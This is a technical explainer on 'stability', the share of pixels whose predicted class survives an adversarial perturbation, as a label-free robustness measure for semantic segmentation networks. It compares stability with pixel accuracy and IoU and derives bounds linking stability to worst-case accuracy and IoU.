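# Stability as a label-free measure of segmentation robustness under attack

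## Segmentation, adversarial perturbations and missing labels

In computer vision, semantic segmentation assigns one class to each pixel of an image. In a photograph taken from a car, a segmentation model might mark pixels as road, pavement, pedestrian or sky. In a frame from an endoscope, it marks the pixels that belong to a polyp. Researchers normally score such a model against reference labels, called the ground truth, which people usually draw. They also use these labels to measure robustness. They make the most harmful small change to the image that they can find, then count how many pixels in the model's output still match the ground truth.

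Stability measures segmentation robustness without ground-truth labels. It is the share of pixels whose predicted class under attack is the same as on the unaltered image. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) named this measure in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* and justified it on practical grounds, since the usual measures need ground truth, which is unavailable when a system is in use.

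### From image to mask

A segmentation network computes a number, called a logit, for each class at every pixel. A higher logit means that the network favours that class more. In *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016) showed how to get logits from a classifier, a network built for the simpler job of naming the main object in a photograph. Such a classifier passes the image through layers of small filters, shrinks the grid along the way, and ends in layers that discard position. They converted those last layers into convolutions, which apply the same filter weights at every location, so that the output keeps a spatial layout. One of their networks turns a 500 × 500 image into a 10 × 10 grid.

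A final filter gives each cell of the coarse grid 21 scores, one for each of the 20 object classes in the PASCAL VOC dataset and one for background. Interpolation then stretches the grid back to full size, giving each pixel a weighted average of the scores in the nearest cells. The resulting outlines are blurred, so the network also adds scores from earlier layers, where the grid is finer.

In the last step, the model compares each pixel's logits u₁, …, u_K, one for each of K classes, and assigns the pixel the class k with the largest u_k. The resulting grid of classes is the mask. This notation follows *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023).

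Keeping only the highest-scoring class for each pixel discards information about how close the other classes were. If one pixel has logits of 4.1 for road, 3.9 for pavement and −2.0 for car, and another has 9.0, 1.0 and −2.0, the mask labels both "road", though raising the first pixel's pavement logit by 0.2 would tie it with road.

### Pixel accuracy and IoU

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels whose predicted class equals the ground truth. Intersection over union (IoU) scores one class at a time. It divides the pixels that the prediction and the ground truth both assign to the class by the pixels that at least one of them assigns to it:

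IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pixels in the class that the model labels correctly, FP the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN the number in the class that it misses. Mean IoU is the average IoU over classes.

A 10 × 10 image has 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels. A model labels 6 of the pedestrian pixels correctly, the other 4 as road, and 2 road pixels as pedestrian. It gets 88 + 6 = 94 pixels right. Its IoU for pedestrian is 6 / (6 + 2 + 4), or 50%. A second model labels every pixel as road.

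| Prediction | Pixel accuracy | IoU, road | IoU, pedestrian | Mean IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finds 6 of 10 pedestrian pixels | 94% | 93.6% | 50% | 71.8% |
| Road everywhere | 90% | 90% | 0% | 45% |

A model that detects most of the pedestrian scores only four points higher in pixel accuracy than one that misses the pedestrian entirely. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) warn in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that on imbalanced data, accuracy can approach 100% for a model that always predicts the majority class. The gap between pixel accuracy and mean IoU is also wide on real images. The best network of Shelhamer and colleagues scored 91.2% in pixel accuracy and 65.5% in mean IoU on PASCAL images, where about three quarters of the labelled pixels were background.

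IoU is also affected by object size. Benchmarks pool the counts over the whole test set, so large objects dominate within each class. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran et al., 2016) therefore added a variant that gives more weight to the pixels of small objects. Because of this pooling, mean IoU in its usual form is defined for a test set, not for a single image. Pixel accuracy is defined for each image. Stability has the same form, so it is also insensitive to small objects when computed over the whole image.

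### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ, added to an image x, that is chosen to change the network's output. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, give two reasons why these perturbations matter. An attacker could use one against a driverless car or a diagnostic system. Even without an attacker, their existence means a network may fail on an ordinary image almost identical to one it handles correctly.

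"Small" needs a definition, since with unlimited freedom an attacker could replace the whole picture. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed, and a norm says how to measure the change:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. With ε = 8/255, every red, green and blue value in the image may move by up to 8 of the 255 steps on the usual scale, all at once.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. An attacker can spread this budget thinly over the image or spend it in one place.

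Arnab and colleagues tested ℓ∞ budgets from 0.25 to 32 steps. Every model already made errors at 0.25. They estimate that the perturbation becomes visible to the naked eye at about 4 steps, and at 32 it is conspicuous.

Perturbation budgets in different norms are hard to compare. Massena and colleagues use ℓ2 budgets of 0.1 and 0.17 on 1024 × 1024 street images, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.1 spread evenly over the roughly 3.1 million colour values in such an image changes each by 0.1/√3,145,728 ≈ 0.00006, about one seventieth of a colour step (1/255), while the same budget spent on one value changes it by about 25 steps. An ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of about 7. A robustness figure at "ε = 0.1" is therefore hard to interpret without the norm, the colour scale and the image size.

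An attack on an image classifier has one decision to change. A segmentation network makes a decision at every pixel, and flipping one of them barely harms the mask, so the attacker looks for a single δ that flips as many as possible. Croce and colleagues write the problem as

maximise Σₐ L(f(x + δ)ₐ, yₐ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where a runs over the pixels, f(x + δ)ₐ is the vector of logits at pixel a, yₐ is the true class there, and L is a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. The altered colour values must also stay within the valid range.

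The sum typically has 100,000 terms or more, all of which depend on the same δ. The scores of nearby pixels also depend on overlapping regions of the image. In the network that Shelhamer and colleagues chose as their base, each coarse score depends on a region 404 pixels wide. A change that pushes one pixel towards the wrong class can push its neighbour back towards the right one. For this reason, Croce and colleagues consider attacking segmentation a much harder optimisation problem than attacking classification.

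The formula also contains yₐ, the ground truth. Written this way, the attack itself needs labels.

### Attacks and certificates

A(δ) is the pixel accuracy on the image perturbed by δ, and A* is the lowest accuracy that any δ within the budget can produce. We would like to know A*, but nobody can compute it exactly for networks of realistic size. There are two ways to narrow down its value.

An attack searches for a harmful δ and reports the accuracy there. Since A* is the minimum, the reported accuracy can only be equal to it or higher. A successful attack therefore proves that a failure exists, but an unsuccessful one proves very little, because a better search might have succeeded. Croce and colleagues ran several attacks on one of their own robustly trained networks, all at an ℓ∞ budget of 12/255. The network classified 92.7% of pixels correctly on clean images, 56.6% under an existing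 attack called CosPGD, 45.3% under another called SegPGD, and 28.1% under their own combination of attacks. Testing with CosPGD alone would have overestimated the network's worst-case accuracy by at least a factor of two, and the true worst case may be below 28.1%.

A certificate comes from the other side. It is a proof, usually based on some property of the network, that no δ within the budget can push accuracy below a value c. Together the two give

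c ≤ A* ≤ A(δ found by the attack)

and the same inequality holds with stability in place of accuracy. The bracket can be wide. When Massena and colleagues attacked their certified networks on 500 photographs of pets, the distance between the certificate and the attacked accuracy grew with ε. Part of the reason is that their proof allows for changes to the logits that no real image could cause, and part is that attacks miss the worst perturbation. A certificate also covers only the norm and budget it names. It is silent about fog, or about a perturbation slightly over the limit. Some certificates, those that rest on random sampling, hold only with a stated high probability.

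### Why the labels are missing

Labelling images for segmentation is slow. Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from 50 cities, mostly in Germany, contains 5,000 finely labelled images. Cordts and colleagues report that annotation and quality control took more than 1.5 hours per image on average, or over 7,500 hours in total. For another 20,000 images they used rough polygons, which took under 7 minutes per image but were less accurate at the edges of objects. Even the fine labels are not exact. When two annotators independently labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of pixels, or 98% after excluding those that either had marked as unclear.

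Labelling takes longer in the conditions where robustness matters most. Cordts and colleagues deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) covers fog, night, rain and snow, and each of its 4,006 images took 3.3 hours to label. Even people cannot make out parts of such images. The annotators first labelled only what they were sure of, then filled in more using the surrounding video and a picture of the same place in clear daylight. A car driving through a foggy place for the first time has no clear-weather picture of it to use.

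The survey *Semantic Image Segmentation* (2023) reports that semi-automatic tools have cut annotation time for common urban classes, and Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, roughly doubled their annotation throughput by having AI models check the proposed masks. Faster annotation helps people who are building a dataset, but it does much less for a system already in use, which has to act on each image before anyone could label it. Gupta and Singla (2026), in *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, note that live colonoscopy has no ground truth, so nobody can compute an IoU and the model can fail silently. Hospitals also face the problem over longer periods. Cosarinsky, Billot and colleagues (2025), in *ConfIC-RCA*, point out that changes in patient demographics or scanning protocols can break a deployed model when few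 reference annotations are available to reveal the failure.

Some newer models lack even a fixed list of classes. SAM 3, from Meta, takes a short noun phrase and marks everything in the image that fits it. Carion and colleagues call this task "intrinsically ambiguous". For example, "mouse" may mean the animal or the device, and a mirror may or may not include its frame. They collected annotations from three experts for their test data and allowed more than one valid reading. The original Segment Anything Model (SAM) returns a mask around a point that the user picks but assigns no class, so an attacker cannot make it label road as pavement.

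*Attack-SAM* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2023) measures robustness without ground truth by comparing the model's mask after the attack with its own mask before it. If the image is not perturbed, the IoU between the two is 1 by construction. The strongest attack in the paper, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, reduced the average IoU to about 0.05, which clearly shows that the model is fragile.

Some methods estimate correctness on unlabelled images, but they rely on other labelled images or a second model. Li and colleagues adjust a network's confidence until it matches its true performance on a labelled validation set, then use the adjusted confidence as the estimate for new images. Gupta and Singla compare the mask with one from a second, separately trained model. Cosarinsky and colleagues give the new prediction to another model as an example for segmenting labelled reference images.

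Stability requires only the model under test and its clean prediction, the output on the unperturbed image. It measures whether altering the image within the budget would change that output. It does not measure whether the output is correct, which a surgeon or a driver would also want to know. A network that misses a polyp in the clean frame and in every perturbed version has a stability of 100% on those pixels.

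## How stability is defined

Stability and pixel accuracy have the same formula, except for the mask that the prediction has to match. Let x be an image, δ a perturbation and S a set of pixels. At pixel a, the network predicts the class ŷₐ(x) on the clean image and ŷₐ(x + δ) on the perturbed one, and the ground truth is yₐ. In this notation, Massena and colleagues define

pixel accuracy = (1/|S|) Σₐ 1[ŷₐ(x + δ) = yₐ]

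stability = (1/|S|) Σₐ 1[ŷₐ(x + δ) = ŷₐ(x)]

where a runs over the pixels in S and |S| is their number. The indicator 1[·] equals 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so each sum counts matching pixels.

With no perturbation (δ = 0), the second formula compares ŷₐ(x) with itself, so stability is 1 for every model, even an inaccurate one. Pixel accuracy at δ = 0 is the model's ordinary accuracy. The score before the attack therefore often makes it easy to tell which reference a paper uses. For example, *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) reports an attack that cut mean IoU from 70.24% to 4.61% on videos in which a text prompt names the object to segment. A score against the model's own clean mask would have started at 100%, so the paper must use a different reference.

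The formula still does not specify where the clean mask comes from, which pixels belong to S, how to measure agreement or which perturbation to apply. Two researchers who both compare a model with its own clean output can differ on all of these, and then their numbers are not comparable.

### The reference mask

The idea of using a model's own output as the reference is older than the name "stability". In image classification, the fooling rate of a perturbation is the share of images whose predicted label changes when an attacker adds it. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the fooling rate to other tasks, including segmentation. They take any performance metric M with a maximum value R and put the clean output where the ground truth would normally go:

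GFR(M) = (R − M(perturbed output, clean output)) / R

If M is pixel accuracy, then R = 1 and the Generalized Fooling Rate (GFR) is exactly 1 − stability. Mopuri and colleagues argue that a fooling rate should measure the change in a model's output, so a model that performs poorly should still count as robust if its output barely changes under attack.

Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, used the clean prediction for a different reason. An attacker does not have the ground truth either. To erase pedestrians from a mask, the attacker first has to find them, and can do so by running the network on the clean image.

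Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SAM Meets UAP*, describe a common attack that saves the model's clean output as the "ground-truth" and then searches for a perturbation that moves the output away from it. They found that this works on SAM for a single image but poorly for a universal perturbation, which has to fool the model on every image, so their own attack targets the model's internal features. They note that universal attacks on classifiers assume the clean predictions are correct. Stability requires this assumption only when a change in the output is interpreted as an error.

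Under randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the image, the reference is the smoothed model's clean mask, not the raw network's. The two masks can differ even without an attack, so a stability figure for one model does not apply to the other.

Researchers also score targeted attacks by how closely the output matches the mask the attacker wants, which is a different quantity from stability. Metzen and colleagues built a perturbation that made one network output a chosen street scene whatever the input, then tried it on a second network, PSPNet. PSPNet's IoU with the ground truth fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but its IoU with the chosen scene was only 9.5%. The attack ruined the mask without producing the chosen scene, so one minus the success rate of a targeted attack can be much higher than stability.

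### Which pixels to include

Massena and colleagues also use sets smaller than the whole image. In their polyp example, S contains every pixel that the network labels as polyp on the clean frame. If an attack changes all of those labels to healthy tissue, stability on S is 0, however small the polyp is. S can also be a single connected region of polyp pixels, so that two polyps in the same frame get separate scores.

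Both sets come from the clean prediction and need no labels. The false negative rate, which Massena and colleagues also certify, is computed on the ground-truth polyp pixels. The predicted and ground-truth polyp pixels differ most when the network misses the polyp completely. With no predicted polyp pixels, S is empty and the formula divides zero by zero. Anyone averaging over many frames has to drop such frames or assign them a value, and some of them will be frames where the network missed a polyp.

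Metzen and colleagues show how much stability can depend on the choice of S. They built one perturbation to hide pedestrians in any street scene while leaving the rest of the mask unchanged. They optimised it on Cityscapes training images, changing each colour value by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale, and tested it on validation images. The perturbation changed the class of 92% of the pixels that the network had labelled as pedestrian on the clean images, so stability on those pixels was 8%. On the remaining pixels, it was 86%.

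If pedestrians made up 1% of the pixels, stability over the whole image would be 0.01 × 8% + 0.99 × 86%, or about 85%. Nearly all of the loss would come from background pixels that the attackers were trying to preserve. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes another attack scored the same way, by the share of pixels changed in a chosen class and the share preserved in the others.

S can also be the region an attacker aims at. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) altered parts of the image outside the objects they wanted the network to mislabel, such as the road to change the prediction for a car. For untargeted attacks, their success rate is the share of pixels in S whose class differs from the clean prediction, which equals one minus stability on S. None of their experiments used ground truth. Pixels outside S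 kept their class more than 98% of the time, so a whole-image average would have hidden much of the effect.

### Pixel share or overlap

Agreement between two masks can be measured as the share of pixels that match or as an IoU. Suppose a network labels 100 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image as pedestrian and the rest as background. Under attack, it labels the pedestrian pixels as background too. Measured as the share of matching pixels, stability over the whole image is 99%, because the other 9,900 pixels have not changed.

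The pedestrian's IoU with the clean mask is 0, because no pixel is labeled pedestrian in both masks. The background's IoU is 9,900/10,000 = 0.99, so the mean over the two classes is 0.495, even though the two masks agree on 99% of pixels.

Stability on the predicted pedestrian pixels also falls to 0 here, but it is not the same as IoU. If the clean mask has P pixels of a class, and the attack removes l of them and adds g new ones elsewhere, then

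stability on the class = (P − l) / P

IoU with the clean mask = (P − l) / (P + g)

IoU is lower whenever the class gains new pixels and keeps at least some of its old ones. The table gives three ways to change exactly 100 pixels in the example.

| Change under attack | Stability, whole image | Stability, predicted pedestrian | IoU, pedestrian | Mean IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 pedestrian pixels become background | 99% | 0% | 0 | 0.495 |
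| 50 pedestrian pixels become background, 50 background pixels become pedestrian | 99% | 50% | 0.333 | 0.662 |
| 100 background pixels become pedestrian | 99% | 100% | 0.5 | 0.745 |

In the last row, the predicted pedestrian has doubled in size, but stability on its original pixels is still 100%. To detect phantom pedestrians, a tester would need IoU, or stability also measured on the background pixels.

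Han and colleagues score their attack on SAM by the IoU between the clean and attacked masks, as Zhang and colleagues did. They found that the attack shrinks the mask when the user selects an object with a point and enlarges it when the user draws a box. Stability measured only on the clean mask's pixels would fall when the mask shrinks but could stay the same when it grows.

The gap between pixel share and IoU is also large on street scenes. Nakka and Salzmann placed the same patch in the centre of 400 Cityscapes images. They optimised the patch, which covered 2.3% of each image, to change the mask everywhere. For a fully convolutional network, 4% of pixels changed class, which is a stability of 96%, while the mean IoU with the clean mask was 0.78. For PSANet, which uses context from the whole image at every pixel, stability was 40% and the mean IoU was 0.22. PSANet looks far more fragile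 by both measures. For the fully convolutional network, the mean IoU suggests that some of the smaller classes changed a good deal, which the stability of 96% would not show on its own.

### Which perturbation to apply

Stability, as defined above, is a function of δ. Worst-case stability is its minimum over every δ within the budget. Average stability is its mean over random perturbations, such as the uniform noise that Mopuri et al. and Han et al. use as a baseline. Stability can also be measured under a universal perturbation, a single δ that the attacker prepares in advance and adds to every image, as Metzen et al. did in their pedestrian attack.

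Worst-case stability is never higher than stability under random noise or a fixed δ within the same budget, because its minimum includes every random draw and every fixed δ. High stability under noise is therefore only weak evidence of high worst-case stability.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) defines a related score, the Robustness Value, as the percentage of pixels that keep their original class across a whole set of perturbed images, with a probabilistic guarantee. Its method sorts pixels into robust, non-robust and unknown, and only the robust ones count towards the score. The Robustness Value is close to worst-case stability, but it considers the worst perturbation for each pixel separately, whereas worst-case stability uses one perturbation for the whole image.

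Suppose that one perturbation flips the left half of the mask, another flips the right half, and none flips more than half. Worst-case stability is 50%. The share of pixels that no perturbation can flip is 0, since every pixel changes under one of the two. In general,

(1/|S|) Σₐ min 1[ŷₐ(x + δ) = ŷₐ(x)] ≤ min (1/|S|) Σₐ 1[ŷₐ(x + δ) = ŷₐ(x)]

where both minima are over δ within the budget. A pixel-by-pixel guarantee is thus a valid lower bound on worst-case stability, though it may be a very loose one. An attacker has only one δ to spend on the whole image, and the bound on the left ignores this.

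### Two questions about robustness

Massena and colleagues distinguish two questions that a robustness test can answer, and both apply to pixel accuracy, IoU or stability:

- Given a budget ε, how low can the score fall?
- Given an amount of damage, what budget does an attacker need to cause it?

For stability, the answer to the first question is the worst-case stability, V(ε). The answer to the second is the stability radius, r(q), where q is the share of predictions that the attacker wants to change:

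V(ε) = min stability(δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

r(q) = the smallest ε for which V(ε) ≤ 1 − q

V(ε) never rises as ε grows, because a larger budget still allows every smaller perturbation. A single curve of V against ε would therefore show both the share of predictions that stay unchanged at a given budget and the budget needed to change a given share. If V is 80% at ε = 0.1 and 45% at ε = 0.3, the budget needed to change half of the predictions lies between 0.1 and 0.3. As with worst-case accuracy, testers can only bound these quantities.

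According to Massena and colleagues, most attacks and defences address the first question. It suits cases where the attacker's abilities can be specified, but a budget like ε = 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm is hard to connect to a real threat. The second question requires choosing an amount of damage instead of a budget, which may be easier. In their polyp example, Massena and colleagues ask what budget would change at least 90% of the pixels in one predicted polyp.

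The definition also applies to a single pixel. *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a pixel's robustness as the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction, which is the stability radius when S contains only that pixel. However, the paper's score for a fixed budget requires ground truth, because it counts the largest number of pixels that can go from correct to incorrect.

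Massena and colleagues use a version of the second question to describe a network's robustness independently of its accuracy. Their measure, stability@50, is a lower bound on the smallest perturbation budget that changes at least 50% of the network's pixel predictions. Its value is a perturbation size, not a percentage. A stability@50 of 0.3 in the ℓ2 norm would mean that no perturbation smaller than 0.3 can change half of the mask, though the smallest one that can may be larger than 0.3. They plotted stability@50 against mean IoU for a small network to show the trade-off between accuracy and robustness under their training method.

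(The threshold γ in their equations needs some care. For pixel accuracy, it first stands for the accuracy that must survive and then for the share of pixels that the attacker must change. The two readings coincide at 50%, so stability@50 is unaffected, but at 90% one reading requires the attacker to change nine tenths of the pixels and the other only one tenth.)

Stability@50 is a poor measure of robustness on small objects. In the pedestrian example, an attacker has to change the predicted class of 5,000 pixels to reach the 50% mark but only 100 to erase the pedestrian. A network could therefore have a high stability@50 even if a tiny perturbation erases the pedestrian. Setting S to the predicted pedestrian pixels would fix this, since 50% of S would then be 50 pixels.

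### Scores relative to clean performance

Some scores take clean performance into account but still need labels. Arnab and colleagues compared networks of differing accuracy, and wanted a measure of robustness that allowed for this. They used the IoU Ratio:

IoU Ratio = IoU(attacked prediction, ground truth) / IoU(clean prediction, ground truth)

with both IoUs computed over the whole dataset. Like stability, it equals 1 when there is no perturbation (as long as the clean IoU is not zero). Unlike stability, it needs the ground truth in both the numerator and the denominator. Arnab and colleagues found that the ratio and the absolute IoU typically ranked the networks in the same order. Massena and colleagues mention a similar option for their second question, where the attacker's goal is to push accuracy below half of its clean value. This needs labels as well.

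The IoU Ratio can stay near 1 while the mask changes considerably. Pixels that go from right to wrong lower the labelled score, but pixels that go from wrong to right raise it and can cancel the loss. Both kinds of change reduce agreement with the clean mask.

Mopuri and colleagues tested four networks on 736 PASCAL images, once with random noise of up to 10 colour steps and once with a universal perturbation of the same maximum size. They reported both the mean IoU with the ground truth and GFR. For the universal perturbation, the table uses the one they made from only the mean and range of the colour values, without any images. "Agreement" is the mean IoU with the clean mask, or 1 − GFR.

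| Network | Clean mean IoU | Noise: IoU Ratio | Noise: agreement | Attack: IoU Ratio | Attack: agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FCN-Alex | 46.2% | 0.989 | 0.857 | 0.224 | 0.134 |
| DL-VGG | 62.1% | 0.984 | 0.893 | 0.570 | 0.410 |
| FCN-8s-VGG | 65.5% | 0.982 | 0.908 | 0.597 | 0.450 |
| DL-RN101 | 74.9% | 0.980 | 0.912 | 0.783 | 0.644 |

Under noise, the two measures rank the networks in opposite orders. FCN-Alex, the least accurate, has the best IoU Ratio and the worst agreement with its clean mask. The IoU Ratios differ by less than 0.01, so their order may not mean much. But FCN-Alex's agreement with its clean mask fell much more than its labelled score did, by 14% compared with about 1%. This is probably because it was already wrong on many pixels, so much of the change didn't lower its labelled score.

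Both measures rank the networks in the same order under the universal perturbation. Agreement is still 0.09 to 0.16 lower than the IoU Ratio for every network, so replacing one score with the other would change how robust a network looks.

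## What stability implies about accuracy

Agreement with the clean mask and a score against labels gave different impressions of the four networks that Mopuri and colleagues tested. But the two measures can differ by only so much. If we know how accurate a network was before an attack and how much of its mask survived, we can calculate a range for its accuracy under attack. The meaning of that range depends on how we define a successful attack. Researchers have used three definitions, and stability matches only one of them.

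### Three definitions of a successful attack

Take a classifier h that assigns the class h(x) to an input x, and let c(x) be the true class. An attacker replaces x with a nearby input x′. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare the new prediction h(x′) with:

- **Prediction change:** the attack succeeds if h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the new prediction differs from the old one.
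- **Corrupted instance:** the attack succeeds if h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the new prediction differs from the true class of the original input.
- **Error region:** the attack succeeds if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the new prediction is wrong for the input that the classifier actually received.

Under each definition, adversarial risk is the probability that a random input has a successful x′ within the budget. Robustness is the average distance from an input to the nearest successful x′.

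In segmentation, we can apply each condition to every pixel and count. The share of pixels that meet the prediction-change condition under a perturbation δ is 1 − stability. The share that meet the corrupted-instance condition is 1 − pixel accuracy, provided that the labels are those of the original image, as in most robustness tests. The error-region condition would need a new set of labels for the perturbed image. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, point out that testers usually have no such labels, and they build their own risk measure on the corrupted-instance definition instead. (The match with risk is not exact. Risk allows a separate x′ for every input, while a segmentation attack has one δ for all the pixels of an image.)

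The definitions coincide under two assumptions. The first is that the clean prediction is correct, so h(x) = c(x) and prediction change is the same as corrupted instance. The second is that the perturbation does not change the ground truth, so c(x′) = c(x) and corrupted instance is the same as error region. Diochnos and colleagues consider both assumptions reasonable when the two images look alike to people and the classifier is right about the clean one.

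At small attack budgets, it is plausible that the true labels of most pixels stay the same. The assumption that the clean prediction is correct almost never holds for a whole mask. The best network of Shelhamer and colleagues had a pixel accuracy of 91.2%, so its clean prediction was wrong on nearly 9% of pixels.

### A case where the definitions diverge

Diochnos and colleagues proved that the three definitions can give very different answers, using a problem simple enough to analyse by hand. The input is a string of bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true class is positive only if every bit on a certain list is 1 (a monotone conjunction). The classifier is a rule of the same kind with its own list, which may be wrong. An attacker flips bits, and the size of the perturbation is the number of flips.

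Let m be the number of bits on the classifier's list and t the number on the true list. The table gives the average number of flips an attacker needs.

| Definition | Average flips needed |
| --- | --- |
| Prediction change | m/2 + 2^(−m) |
| Corrupted instance | between m/4 and m + 1/2 |
| Error region, wrong list | between min(m, t)/16 and min(m, t) + 1 |
| Error region, correct list | infinite |

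We can check the prediction-change formula by counting the flips needed to change the prediction. In a typical string, half of the m listed bits are 0, and the attacker has to turn all of them into 1s to get a positive prediction. The rare strings that are already positive need only one flip, and neither count depends on the true list.

They then trained classifiers on strings of 100 bits with a standard algorithm, FIND-S. It starts with a list of all 100 bits and removes any bit that is 0 in a positive training example. If the true list has 20 bits, only about one string in a million is positive, so the 7,232 training examples almost never include one. The classifier then keeps all 100 bits and labels practically every string negative, which is almost always correct because so few strings are positive.

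An attacker needs about 50 bit flips to change this classifier's prediction, but about 10 are enough to make it wrong. The attacker turns the zeros among the 20 bits that determine the true label into 1s, which makes the string truly positive while the classifier still calls it negative. The classifier is therefore about five times as robust when measured by prediction change as when measured by error region. The corrupted-instance measure also gives about 50, because it compares the new prediction with the original, negative label.

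A classifier's prediction can also change without becoming wrong. When the true list had eight bits or fewer, FIND-S always found it exactly. No perturbation can make a perfect classifier wrong, so its error-region robustness is infinite. With an eight-bit list, its prediction still changes after about four flips, because the right answer has changed.

A second learning algorithm, which keeps its lists short, produced classifiers for which all three figures were nearly equal once the true list had 20 bits or more. So the size of the gap depends on the model as well as on the definitions. Bit strings are very different from photographs, but the example rules out any general theorem that would let a tester infer error-region robustness from a prediction-change measure such as stability.

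### Bounds on pixel accuracy

If we keep the original labels, stability constrains accuracy. Let a be the pixel accuracy on the clean image, and let s and r be the stability and pixel accuracy under one perturbation. Every pixel falls into one of four groups.

| | Class unchanged | Class changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct on the clean image | Still correct | Now wrong |
| Wrong on the clean image | Still wrong | Corrected, or wrong in a new way |

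A pixel that is wrong under attack was either wrong before or has changed class. The share of wrong pixels is therefore at most the sum of the other two shares:

1 − r ≤ (1 − a) + (1 − s), which gives r ≥ a + s − 1

The same reasoning works with the roles exchanged. A pixel that changed class must have been wrong before or after, since it cannot have been right both times. This gives r ≤ 1 − a + s. And a pixel that was wrong before is either still wrong or has changed, which gives r ≤ 1 + a − s. Putting the three together,

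a + s − 1 ≤ r ≤ 1 − |a − s|

In an image of 100 pixels with a = 0.9 and s = 0.8, 90 pixels are correct at first and the attack changes the predictions for 20. In the worst case, all 20 changes make correct pixels wrong, and 70 remain correct. In the best case, 10 changes fix the 10 errors and the other 10 make correct pixels wrong, which leaves 90 correct. So r lies between 0.7 and 0.9.

With s = 0.3, 70 pixels change. If all 70 were correct before the attack, 20 correct pixels remain. If 10 of the changes fix the errors and the other 60 make correct pixels wrong, 40 pixels are correct after the attack. So r lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

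Both ranges are 0.2 wide. When a + s is at least 1, the width is 2 × min(1 − a, 1 − s), which is twice the smaller of the clean error rate and the share of changed pixels. An accurate model therefore has a narrow range at any level of stability. A very stable model also has a narrow range, but it is centered near the model's clean accuracy, which may be low.

Where r falls within the range depends on what happens to the original errors. If w is the share of pixels that were wrong and changed class, and f the share that the perturbation corrected, then

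r = a + s − 1 + w + f

Accuracy is at the floor when the perturbation changes predictions only for pixels that were originally correct. With only two classes, such as polyp and healthy tissue, every wrong prediction that changes becomes correct, so f = w.

The bounds hold for any set of pixels S, but a, s and r must all refer to the same set. In the earlier 10 × 10 example, the network labelled 8 pixels as pedestrian, 6 of them correctly. If S is those 8 pixels, clean accuracy is 0.75 on S and 0.94 over the whole image. If an attack changes one of the 8, stability on S is 0.875 and the floor on r is 0.625, or 5 of the 8 pixels. Using 0.94 for a would give a floor of 0.815, which is false if the changed pixel was one of the correct ones. Neither calculation covers the 4 pedestrian pixels that the network missed, because they are outside S.

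The bounds also survive averaging. If a, s and r are averages over many images, the same two inequalities hold between the averages.

### Worst-case accuracy

An attacker who wants to lower accuracy may choose a different perturbation from one who wants to lower stability. The floor holds all the same. Let s\* be the worst-case stability for a given budget and r\* the worst-case accuracy. For every perturbation δ within the budget,

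r(δ) ≥ a + s(δ) − 1 ≥ a + s\* − 1

This includes the δ that minimises accuracy, so r\* ≥ a + s\* − 1. There is a ceiling as well. The perturbation that gives the worst stability also gives some accuracy, which is at most 1 − a + s\*, and the attacker could always leave the image alone and get a. So

a + s\* − 1 ≤ r\* ≤ min(a, 1 − a + s\*)

An attack gives only an upper bound on s\*, so its result cannot replace s\* in the floor. If an attack on a network with a = 0.9 lowers stability to 0.8, the accuracy floor of 0.7 holds only for that perturbation, and a better attack might push accuracy below 0.7. A guaranteed floor needs a proven lower bound on s\*, and a similar relation then holds between the stability and accuracy certificates.

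The ceiling on accuracy still holds when stability is measured with an attack. If an attack lowers stability to 0.3 and a = 0.9, then worst-case accuracy is at most 0.4, even though the attacker never used a label. A successful attack on stability can therefore prove that worst-case accuracy is low, given a value for a.

### Bounds on IoU

Pixel accuracy hides small objects, so a floor on the IoU of a class would often be more useful. It exists, and it has the same form. Let T be the set of pixels that truly belong to the class, P the set that the network assigns to it on the clean image, and Q the set that it assigns under attack. Then

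IoU(T, Q) ≥ IoU(T, P) + IoU(P, Q) − 1

The first term on the right is the clean IoU. The second is the overlap between the attacked mask and the clean mask, which takes the place of stability.

IoU is the similarity index that Paul Jaccard introduced in 1901 for work on plant diversity (Bădică and Bădică, 2026, *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices*). The Jaccard distance d is 1 − IoU, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, d(T, Q) ≤ d(T, P) + d(P, Q). Substituting 1 − IoU for each distance gives the floor.

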